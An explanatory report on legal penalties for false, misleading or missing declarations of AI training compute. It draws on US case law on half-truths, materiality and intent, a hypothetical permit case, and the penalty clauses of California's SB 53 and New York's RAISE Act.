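# Penalties for false or incomplete declarations of AI training activity

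## What AI developers declare about training, and why truthfulness needs a sanction

A declaration of AI training activity is a statement that a developer must give an authority about a training run, the process that produces an AI model. It includes details such as the run's total computation, purpose, site and dates. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required such declarations. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 now impose their own disclosure duties, enforced by fines. A misdeclaration is a declaration that is false, misleading, incomplete or never filed. Declarations would matter much more if governments halted the largest training runs but allowed exceptions, because each exception would depend on figures that only the developer has.

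### Training runs, training compute and thresholds

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called parameters. In training, a program running on thousands of specialised chips repeatedly feeds the model data, measures its errors and adjusts the parameters to reduce them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) single out the "large pre-training run", which builds a model's general capabilities from a large amount of data. Smaller experiments usually come before this run, and fine-tuning and other refinements follow it.

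Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into all this, written as a power of ten. The Commission accepts two ways of estimating it. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they run, H the peak number of operations each can perform per second, and U the share of that peak they reach. The other method starts from the model. For many language models, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. By the hardware formula, 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at half their peak speed would need about three months to perform 10^26 operations.

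Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties. American rules, including SB 53, use a threshold of 10^26. For comparison, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25. A company that trains a model above a legal threshold is a frontier developer, though some laws add a revenue test for a "large" frontier developer.

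A count of operations does not measure danger directly. Belfield argues for relying on the count because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, whereas governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) accordingly treats a threshold as a first filter. Crossing it triggers notification and closer scrutiny, and tests of the model then help determine which precautions are needed.

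The compute threshold has become a less reliable filter. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that the American developer Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. Belfield had expected the threshold to rise over time so that it caught only a handful of systems. Since June 2026, Anthropic has instead argued for cutting it to 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same disclosure. If lawmakers follow that advice, developers will have to declare more runs, and more of those runs will be close enough to the threshold for the accounting to matter.

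### Exempted runs and what their holders would declare

A moratorium on frontier training would prohibit training runs above some threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) outlines a moratorium in which states also restrict research that would make the threshold useless, verify one another's compliance, and let people keep using existing models. An exempted run is one that the authority permits, under conditions, as an exception to the ban.

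*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed scheme. It would prohibit training above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The middle band is the closest the plan comes to a system of exemptions. The upper limit is strict enough to prohibit the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that used roughly 4 × 10^24 operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which include approval in advance.

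No such moratorium is in force, so one has to infer from existing and proposed duties what a permit holder would declare.

The holder would file a forecast before the run, as the Commission's guidelines already call for. Since a developer plans its work and allocates its chips ahead of time, it should estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate crosses 10^25, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining its method. A permit application would need more than this estimate, and Belfield sketches a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence on expected capabilities, information security and plans for testing. This could in time become advance approval, which regulators already require for rocket launches. The application should also state the site and dates, so that an inspector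 knows where and when to go, and the purpose, because an exemption for medical research, for example, would not cover a general-purpose chatbot.

A developer whose estimate falls below the EU threshold must still track its actual and expected compute during the training run, and notify the Commission if the total is going to exceed it. Under a permit with a compute cap, the same duty would require the developer to warn the authority before the run reaches the cap. Belfield also proposes detailed, anonymised usage reports to auditors of the largest data centres.

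Afterwards the holder would declare the final total and any departure from the plan, hand over safety test results, and keep its records for audit. Koopmanschap and Barten list two kinds of audit that could expose a false declaration: cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, and rerunning the declared workload to see whether it gives the declared result. Rerunning is a good way to check the declared work, but a poor way to detect work the developer left out.

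### Why authorities rely on the developer's own figures

Both of the Commission's formulas depend on private information. Chip-hours and utilisation are recorded in the logs of the developer or its cloud provider, and few developers now publish the number of training tokens. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on self-reported compute. None had an independent technical way to check that the figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run.

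The revoked American reporting duty remains a useful precedent. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also covered clusters of chips above a set speed. In Belfield's summary, companies had to notify the government before a frontier run, describe their physical and digital security, report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and share the results of safety tests. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari concludes that the order showed compute reporting to be administratively workable, but that its accuracy and completeness were never tested against anyone trying to cheat.

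Outsiders can estimate the compute behind AI models, within limits that depend on what they can see. Anthropic's disclosure shows that these estimates can be wrong, since co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. IT之家 notes that the leading laboratories usually keep such totals secret for competitive reasons. The disclosure also left gaps. After backslashN (2026) posted the news on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*, a commenter had to guess which Claude models the word "most" covered. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes "systemic opacity" in the industry and recommends a "trust but verify" approach.

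Trust is the weak half of that formula when a cap stops developers from using as much compute as they want. More compute usually produces a more capable model. A developer that admits to an overrun may lose its permit and the money already spent, while one that hides it keeps the model. If the authority believes the declaration, it has little reason to investigate further, and rivals that stayed within their permits fall behind without knowing why.

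This does not mean developers would routinely lie. Anthropic published its figure voluntarily, though McCandlish acknowledged that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. But publishing it put no permit at risk, so it is weak evidence of what a firm would do if the true number could end a training run. Inspections can make concealment harder, but where they fall short, the law has to leave a developer worse off, on average, for lying than for telling the truth. These penalties have received less attention than the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, assign the task of penalising violations to the institutions behind any agreement, but discuss only technical mechanisms.

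### Sanctions, proof and liability

A sanction is any adverse consequence that the law attaches to a breach. Criminal sanctions follow a prosecution and conviction. They can include prison for people and fines for people or companies, and a conviction carries a stigma that owing money does not. Civil sanctions follow a lawsuit by a public authority or a private party, and are usually a payment or a court order. Administrative sanctions are imposed by an agency itself, subject to appeal in court. Countries draw the line between civil and administrative sanctions differently. A civil penalty is money that a wrongdoer pays to the state without a criminal conviction, whether a court or an agency sets the amount.

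The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. It normally lies on the accuser. In an American criminal case, the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil claims need only be shown to be more likely true than not. This is a serious obstacle for training compute, because the accuser must prove a total from records that the accused keeps. Lawmakers can shift the burden, and the EU has done so on a related question. On the Commission's reading, a developer that crosses 10^25 floating-point operations and wants to avoid the "systemic risk" label must provide evidence that its model lacks the relevant capabilities. A permit could likewise require its holder to prove the declared total, at least to keep the permit. Requiring a defendant to do so in a criminal case would be much harder to defend.

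Laws also differ on state of mind (what the declarant knew or intended). Some penalise a wrong figure regardless of fault. Others require negligence (a lack of reasonable care), recklessness (seeing a serious risk of error and going ahead anyway), actual knowledge that the statement is false, or wilfulness (roughly, a deliberate breach).

Liability for a false or incomplete declaration can fall on the company for what its employees did or failed to do (firm liability), or on an employee, officer or director personally (individual liability). Many people work on a large training run, and the engineer who counts the operations may never see the form that goes to the authority. Some laws therefore require a certification, a named person's signed statement that the declaration is true and complete, so that at least one individual cannot claim to be unaware of having made it.

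### One permit, three versions

One invented case can be used to compare laws that otherwise have little in common. A moratorium is in force, and a developer holds a permit for one exempted run of up to 1.0 × 10^26 operations. That limit is a hundred times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, but it matches the threshold in the American rules. Under the permit, the total expressly includes the main run, any compute used to generate training data, and any restart, even an abandoned one. The developer declares 0.9 × 10^26 operations.

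| Item | Operations | Declared? |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 0.9 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Generating training data | 0.4 × 10^26 | No |
| Abandoned restart | 0.3 × 10^26 | No |
| True total under the permit | 1.6 × 10^26 | |

On paper the run is 10% under the cap. In fact it is 60% over.

In version A, people at the developer know that the permit counts all three items, and they deliberately leave out two so that the run appears to comply.

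In Version B, the numbers are the same, but the developer adopted in good faith an accounting method that counts only the main run. This mistake is plausible. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, so a method that ignored the rest missed little. Such a method now misses more because of synthetic data (training text that another model writes) and heavier later stages of training, which the rules often fail to count.

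The EU's method would count part of the undeclared compute. The Commission includes compute spent on private synthetic data that the developer discards, so if a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps ten, all 100 count. The guidelines do not mention abandoned restarts, but they exclude compute that improves a model only through the lessons people learn from it, and a developer could argue in good faith that this covers a failed restart. Without the restarts, the total is 1.3 × 10^26, still well over the cap. The Commission's tolerance for error would not help the developer, because it covers estimates accurate to within 30% of the reported figure and the true total here is 78% above it. A permit with a hard cap also has to specify whether the cap applies to the estimate or to the top of the range, since an estimate of 0.9 × 10^26 with a 30% margin reaches almost 1.2 × 10^26.

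In version C the developer performs the same 1.6 × 10^26 operations and files nothing, for whatever reason. The authority has no false figure to point to and may not know that the run took place. A law that penalizes only false statements would miss this case, so a duty to file needs its own penalty. In the EU, a developer that crosses 10^25 operations and fails to notify the Commission can face a fine.

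## What makes a declaration false, incomplete or missing

A declaration can fail in five ways, and a law that covers one of them may not cover the others. A false statement does not match the facts. A half-truth is accurate but misleads because of what it leaves out. A pure omission leaves out a subject without making anything else in the declaration misleading. A failure to file means the whole declaration is missing. An estimate or opinion may prove wrong even though the person who gave it was sincere and careful.

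The leading American cases on these distinctions concern shareholders, a film producer's bank accounts and an unpaid loan, but their reasoning carries over to training compute fairly well. For the developer with a permit capped at 1.0 × 10^26 operations, the five failures might look like this:

| What the developer does | Type of failure |
|---|---|
| Enters 0.9 × 10^26 as the total when the total is 1.6 × 10^26 | False statement |
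| Writes that the main run used 0.9 × 10^26 operations, and stops there | Half-truth |
| Files a security plan that has nothing to do with compute, and never mentions an abandoned restart | Pure omission |
| Files nothing | Failure to file |
| Forecasts 0.9 × 10^26 in good faith for a run that ends up taking 1.2 × 10^26 | Estimate that proves wrong |

### Silence and half-truths

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) on the difference between a half-truth and a pure omission. A Macquarie subsidiary stored No. 6 fuel oil, a heavy fuel with a high sulphur content. A United Nations agency had adopted a rule, IMO 2020, that would sharply limit the sulphur in ships' fuel. Moab, an investor, accused Macquarie of concealing what the rule would do to the storage business.

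Moab relied on two provisions of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Item 303 requires companies to discuss known trends that are likely to affect their results. *The Bounds of Silence*, a note on the case by the law firm Manatt, quotes the second provision, an anti-fraud rule called Rule 10b-5(b). The rule prohibits untrue statements of material fact and the omission of material facts needed to keep "the statements made" from misleading. Moab argued that breaking Item 303 was enough to break Rule 10b-5(b) as well.

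The Court unanimously disagreed. Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"* reports the Court's definition of a pure omission as saying nothing in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning. A half-truth tells "the truth only so far as it goes", a phrase that Baker and Dikkers (2024) quote in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab*. In the Court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake makes a pure omission if he doesn't mention it to his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert. Rule 10b-5(b) covers only the half-truth because, as the law firm Faegre Drinker summarises the reasoning, the rule exists to ensure that statements already made are "clear and complete". Congress knew how to penalise pure omissions too, and did so in Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which also covers leaving out a fact that the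 law required a company to state.

Silence can still be unlawful after Macquarie. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Moab could not use a fraud rule to enforce a disclosure duty, but it noted that investors can still sue when a breach of Item 303 turns a statement into a half-truth, and that the SEC can enforce Item 303 itself.

An authority that issues training permits could lose the same way if its only sanction were for fraud. To avoid this, it could copy the wording of section 11(a) and penalise any omission of required information. It could also design the form so that an omission implies an answer. If the form requires a list of abandoned restarts and the developer leaves the space blank, most readers will take the blank to mean "none". It would be better still to require the developer to write "none". The strongest option is to have an officer sign the statement "this declaration is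 complete", which any missing item would make false.

### Answers that are literally true

Half-truths are riskier for the speaker under some laws than others. Bronston v. United States (1973) concerned testimony that the film producer Samuel Bronston gave under oath during his company's bankruptcy. A creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. When the lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one, Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. That was also true, but he had kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years.

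In Bronston v. United States (1973), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed a perjury conviction because the defendant's answer was misleading but not false. The Court thought that a lawyer who hears an evasive answer should ask again. An authority can't do that with a written form, so the drafters have to include the follow-up questions in advance or give inspectors the power to interview staff afterwards.

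Thompson v. United States (2025) comes even closer to the compute example. Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from a Chicago bank in three loans. The bank failed, and when a company working for a federal agency sought repayment, he disputed the balance and said he had borrowed $110,000, the size of the first loan. Prosecutors charged him under a statute that prohibits false statements to the agency. The Court held that the statute does not cover statements that are misleading but true, and sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether Thompson's words were false in context.

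A developer that reports the operations used in its main run but omits those used to generate data is telling a half-truth. It would have a real defence under a statute that, like the one in Thompson, prohibits only false statements. Rule 10b-5(b), by contrast, expressly covers misleading half-truths. A permit law meant to cover half-truths therefore needs the word "misleading" as well as "false".

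### Estimates and opinions

A permit application consists largely of forecasts, and a forecast can turn out wrong even if no one lied. The leading case is Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it for taking kickbacks from drug makers, and investors argued that its statement of belief was untrue.

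The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. It left three routes to liability:

- The speaker did not actually hold the opinion. A developer that forecasts 0.9 × 10^26 while its internal schedule shows 1.2 × 10^26 has misstated its own belief.
- The opinion contains a false fact. "We expect to stay under the cap because we have 20,000 chips" is a false statement if the developer has 30,000.
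- The speaker leaves out facts about the basis for the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume. The Court's example was a company that declares its conduct lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A compute forecast that nobody calculated would be similar.

The Court also limited the third route. Readers do not expect every fact to support an opinion, so a company does not have to disclose that one junior lawyer had doubts if more senior lawyers approved. By the same reasoning, a developer could leave out one engineer's worry about an overrun, but probably not a warning from the team that planned the run.

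Omnicare gives a developer less protection in a final declaration than in a forecast. The number of operations a finished run took is a matter of past fact, even if the developer has to estimate it partly from chip-hours and utilisation. Adding "we believe" to the figure does not make the count an opinion, but it can make the uncertain inputs a matter of judgement, which is a good reason to require the developer to list them.

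### A dispute about completeness

A disagreement between Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how hard it can be to judge whether an estimate is complete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered, among other things, the risks of automating AI research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. A private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was a speed-up of just under twofold, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

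In November METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). METR did agree, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, though it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

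The public sentence was an estimate, and Anthropic's private central figure supported it, so there is little reason to doubt that the company believed it. The criticism fits better under Omnicare's third route, since the public wording gave readers no sign that Anthropic itself thought the opposite answer plausible. Anthropic could fairly reply that it also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's finding concerns what a report should have conveyed and does not imply that Anthropic broke any law.

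METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot settle the matter. It covers a later date than the August report, and its estimate spans a wide range. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was by then improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but Brinsa reports that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. With that much uncertainty, an authority could rarely prove a figure for research speed false, whereas it could check a count of operations against records much more easily.

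Anthropic did not immediately comment to the Associated Press. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who later disclosed the compute figures for Claude, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a letter on 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a House of Commons committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's October assessment. White did not address the finding that the August report understated the acceleration.

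Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. A permit system would face the same conflict between confidentiality and verification, so it could require a complete confidential declaration to the authority and allow a shorter public one. The law would then need to penalise omissions from the confidential declaration and misleading wording in either.

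In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) found a simpler error. Anthropic's February risk report had miscounted a staff survey by treating one missing response as a negative answer. The report therefore described the survey wrongly, whatever the reason for the error. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Whether an error of that size should have legal consequences depends on whether it was material.

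### What would matter to a permit authority

A materiality requirement prevents liability for trivial errors. The standard American definition comes from TSC Industries v. Northway (1976), a case about disclosure to shareholders voting on a takeover. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote, or in other words, that disclosing it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The Supreme Court rejected a looser test that covered anything a shareholder might consider important, partly because companies would then bury shareholders in trivia to protect themselves.

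Basic v. Levinson (1988) applied this definition to Rule 10b-5 and extended it to events that may never happen. The company Basic had publicly denied merger talks while holding them. The Court said that the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its magnitude.

That approach suits compute forecasts, provided they state the chance of exceeding the cap. Suppose a developer expects a run to take 0.9 × 10^26 operations but sees a one-in-four chance of a restart that would add 0.3 × 10^26. The average outcome is 0.975 × 10^26, just under the cap, but there is a one-in-four chance that the run will reach 1.2 × 10^26 and breach the permit. An authority that enforces a hard cap needs to know that chance, which the average doesn't show.

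Investors and permit authorities make different decisions, so different facts are material to them. The abandoned restart in the invented case took 0.3 × 10^26 operations, or about 17 million hours by the hardware formula on H100 chips running at half their peak speed. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, it would cost roughly $34 million, which shareholders of a company with billions in revenue might reasonably ignore. The restart matters to the authority because it is enough on its own to push the developer's 0.9 × 10^26 over the cap. Similarly, few investors would care if a data centre's street address were wrong, but the error would send an inspector to the wrong building.

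American law already has a test for whether a false statement to officials is material. In Kungys v. United States (1988), about a man who had misstated his date and place of birth when he applied for citizenship, the Supreme Court asked whether the falsehood had a natural tendency to influence the official decision. It does not have to have actually influenced the decision, so an authority could call a developer's false figure material even if it distrusted the figure from the start. Escobar (2016), a case about claims on public money, shows that courts can apply materiality strictly.

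The weakness of this test is that a developer can dispute whether each error was material, while an authority can claim that everything on its form was capable of influencing it. Lawmakers could avoid much of this dispute by specifying in advance that certain errors are material: any error that hides a breach of the cap, any false site or date, and any misstatement of the total by more than a set percentage. Courts would still have to judge the rest, such as a vague description of the run's purpose.

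### What the declarant knew

A wrong figure in a declaration may be an accident or a lie, and legislators have to decide how much the accuser must prove about the declarer's state of mind. The table lists the main options, from easiest to hardest to prove.

| State of mind | What the authority must prove, besides the error | Consequence of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | Nothing | Enforcement is simple, but honest mistakes are punishable too |
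| Negligence | A reasonably careful developer would have avoided the error | Developers have a reason to build good accounting systems, and will argue over what counts as reasonable |
| Recklessness | The declarant saw a serious risk of error and filed anyway | Ignoring a warning is no defence, but failing to notice the risk may be |
| Knowledge | The declarant knew that the statement was false | Honest staff are safe, and managers are better off not asking questions |
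| Wilfulness | The declarant knew, roughly, that the conduct was unlawful | A sincere misreading of the rules can be a complete defence |

The defence in the last row can be broad. In Cheek v. United States (1991), an airline pilot who had stopped filing tax returns testified that he sincerely believed his wages were not taxable income. The Supreme Court held that a sincere misunderstanding of the tax law rules out wilfulness even if it is unreasonable, because ordinary people may struggle to understand such a complicated body of law. A frontier developer with a legal department is a less sympathetic defendant, but rules for counting compute are new and technical, and a court might accept the argument.

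Courts have made it harder for managers to escape a knowledge requirement by avoiding the facts. In Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. This rule would cover a manager who suspects that the total is over the cap and orders staff not to add it up, but not one who never thought about the question.

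Existing laws fall at different points on this scale. California's SB 53 exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Singapore's chemical weapons law extends to reckless false statements. In SuperValu (2023), another case about public money, the Supreme Court looked at what the defendants actually believed. It rejected a defence based on a reasonable reading of the rules, whether or not the defendants had read them that way at the time.

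Lawmakers can set different standards for different penalties. A modest penalty could apply regardless of fault, to make developers correct and complete their filings, while prison could require proof of knowledge. The case for a no-fault penalty is stronger here than for most paperwork, because the developer controls the records that would show what its staff knew. But if the penalty is too heavy, a developer that discovers an honest mistake has a reason to keep quiet about it. Reducing the penalty for prompt correction would ease that problem.

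### Where compute accounting strains the categories

Whether omitting a failed run makes a declaration false depends on what the authority asked for. The invented permit expressly includes abandoned restarts, so a "total" without them is false. If the permit referred only to "compute used to train the model", a developer could argue in good faith for leaving them out, as it could under the Commission's guidelines. Requiring developers to state their counting method best protects both sides. A developer that enters 0.9 × 10^26 and adds "main run only, one restart excluded" has told the authority enough for it to object. They can then argue about the counting rule without anyone having to prove what the developer intended.

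A developer may also lack the figure for data generation if it bought synthetic text from another company or used another company's model to write it. It could honestly enter a careful estimate, labelled as one and with its assumptions listed, but it could not honestly enter zero. A developer that moved the work to an affiliate so that it would not see the logs could be avoiding knowledge in the way that Global-Tech describes.

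Later fine-tuning can make an accurate declaration out of date. Suppose that a developer truthfully declares a final total of 0.95 × 10^26, and three months later uses another 0.1 × 10^26 to improve the same model, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^26. The original declaration was true when the developer filed it, and saying nothing afterwards may be a pure omission. The permit therefore needs a duty to update by a deadline and a rule on how long further training counts towards the cap. If the developer repeats the old total in a later filing as though it were current, it makes a new false statement.

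Rounding can hide a breach when the total is close to the cap. If the cap is 10^26 operations, a run of 1.04 × 10^26 exceeds it, but becomes 1.0 × 10^26 at two significant digits, the precision that the European Commission asks for. The developer has followed the instructions and appears to have complied with the cap. The difference is 4 × 10^24 operations, roughly what it took to train DeepSeek-R1. An authority could require developers to round up, or ask separately whether the unrounded total exceeded the cap. A developer that had exceeded it and answered "no" would then be making a plainly false statement.

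The hardest case for any test based on state of mind is a figure that no person checked. For example, a program might add up every job labelled "training" in the cluster's logs but miss the restart because engineers labelled it "debug". An automated system then puts the total on the form. The declaration is false, but no one had any belief about the number. A law that requires knowledge would probably not apply. Negligence fits well, since a careful developer would compare the total with overall chip use before filing. Recklessness would require someone who realised that the system might miss jobs and let it file anyway. The same applies when an AI agent compiles the declaration, because courts look for a state of mind in people, and through them in companies, and have no settled way of finding one in software.

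Certification helps because it puts a person back into the process. By Omnicare's reasoning, an officer who signs "to the best of my knowledge, this total is correct" implies some basis for saying so. If no one had looked at the figure, the signature itself could be misleading.

### Classifying the three versions

In all three versions of the permit case, the developer used 1.6 × 10^26 operations, which exceeded the cap. That is a breach regardless of what the developer declared. The classification here concerns only the declaration.

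Version A is a knowingly false statement, because the staff know how the permit defines the total. They also know that the permit forbids what they are doing, which makes a strong case for wilfulness. The false statement is material under any of the tests above because it hides the breach. Had the staff written only that "the main run used 0.9 × 10^26 operations", that would have been a half-truth, and a prosecutor relying on a statute that covers only false statements would have faced the problem in Thompson.

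Version B contains the same false statement, and it is just as material. The developer's good faith rules out knowledge and wilfulness, but negligence remains likely, because the permit expressly lists data generation and abandoned restarts and a careful reader would have counted them. An exception like SB 53's, which requires a statement to be reasonable as well as sincere, might not protect the developer. The developer's position would be worse if an engineer had questioned the method before filing and managers had gone ahead without asking the authority, because that would be evidence of recklessness. Calling the total an estimate would not excuse the error either, since the mistake was in which operations the developer counted.

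Version C is a failure to file. A rule modelled on 10b-5(b) would not apply unless the developer had said something else that its silence made misleading, such as an assurance that it was complying with its permit. A materiality test adds little, because the entire declaration is missing. The reason could be anything from an overlooked deadline to a plan to conceal the run, and the authority would find it hard to prove the reason without a document to examine. A no-fault penalty for late or missing declarations would apply in every case, and the authority could impose a heavier one if investigators later found evidence of concealment.

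## Civil penalties in frontier AI laws: California, New York and the European Union

California, New York and the European Union all have laws that fine AI developers for misleading disclosures, but only the EU's clearly requires a developer to report its training compute. The two American laws are mainly about catastrophic risk, so a developer can misstate the size of a training run without necessarily breaking them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California, $3 million for repeat violations in New York, and 3% of worldwide turnover in the EU.

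### Who must disclose what under SB 53

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect at the start of 2026. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), AGORA's online copy of the act, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that many. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

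The compute total under SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. The definition does not mention synthetic data or abandoned restarts. Whether the act applies to a model depends on the developer's own count, so a developer that undercounts by enough also escapes the duties that come with a frontier model. If Anthropic counts compute as SB 53 defines it, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 are not frontier models under the act.

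From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in the state's frontier AI law every year and consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered.

| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework: how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Review at least once a year | The public |
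| Transparency report: release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | By the time they release a model | The public |
| Summary of risks from using models inside the company | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same office, or the police or another suitable authority if urgent |

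Developers don't have to state in any of these documents how much compute they used, or where and when they trained the model. The closest thing to a declaration of a training run's purpose is the list of intended uses, which describes the finished model rather than the run.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The full version lets an investigator compare what the company knew with what it published.

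### Which false statements the act prohibits

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only a few listed ways this could happen, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

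The word "misleading" covers half-truths, which avoids the problem prosecutors had in Thompson. The bans also cover statements outside official filings, so they could apply to a blog post or an interview.

Their subject matter is much narrower. A false compute total violates SB 53 only if it misleads people about catastrophic risk or about the framework, or makes one of the required documents non-compliant. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run new safety tests whenever training compute grows fourfold. If it understates its compute, skips the tests and says it followed the framework, it has made a false statement about compliance. It would also violate the act if it used a false total to claim that a model was too small to be dangerous. The same total in a technical paper, with no comment on safety, probably falls outside the act.

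California could argue that compute is a measure of risk, since the act uses it to decide which models to regulate. The developer would answer, with better support in the text, that the act defines catastrophic risk by deaths, damage and specific kinds of misuse, not by compute.

The good-faith exception covers both bans, but the statement must also have been reasonable. An honest but careless statement is therefore still a violation, which puts SB 53 close to a negligence standard. The act does not specify who has to prove good faith, and that could decide a case in which the developer holds all the records.

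### A penalty that shrank during drafting

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, penalizes four violations: failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it.

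The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk and the duty to report incidents cover frontier developers of any size. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has little revenue could therefore mislead the public about catastrophic risk without facing a penalty under this clause. This matters for a moratorium because an authority might well exempt training runs by research organisations with modest revenue.

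California may be able to reach these smaller developers through its Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice that breaks another statute can count as "unlawful" under the UCL, and SB 53 leaves remedies under existing law in place. LawAI, a legal research institute, expects the state to use the UCL to enforce AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data that has no penalty clause of its own. SB 53 is a harder case because legislators limited its penalty clause to large companies, and a court might decide that they meant to spare the others.

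The act also does not specify what counts as one violation. If a developer puts the same false sentence in its framework, a transparency report and three quarterly summaries, the maximum penalty could be $1 million for one violation or $5 million for five.

Earlier drafts were tougher. In *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed changes that legislators had made to satisfy opponents. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and added the good-faith exception. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. For compute declarations, losing the audits may matter as much as the lower penalty, because an auditor with access to the logs is one of the few outsiders who could discover a false figure.

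SB 53 protects certain employees who report violations to the Attorney General, but it does not offer them a share of any penalty. The protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who allocates chips and adds up operations might not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### New York's higher cap for repeat violations

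The penalty clause in New York's RAISE Act follows California's almost word for word. *Section 1427* (New York State Senate, 2026) lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The clause does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

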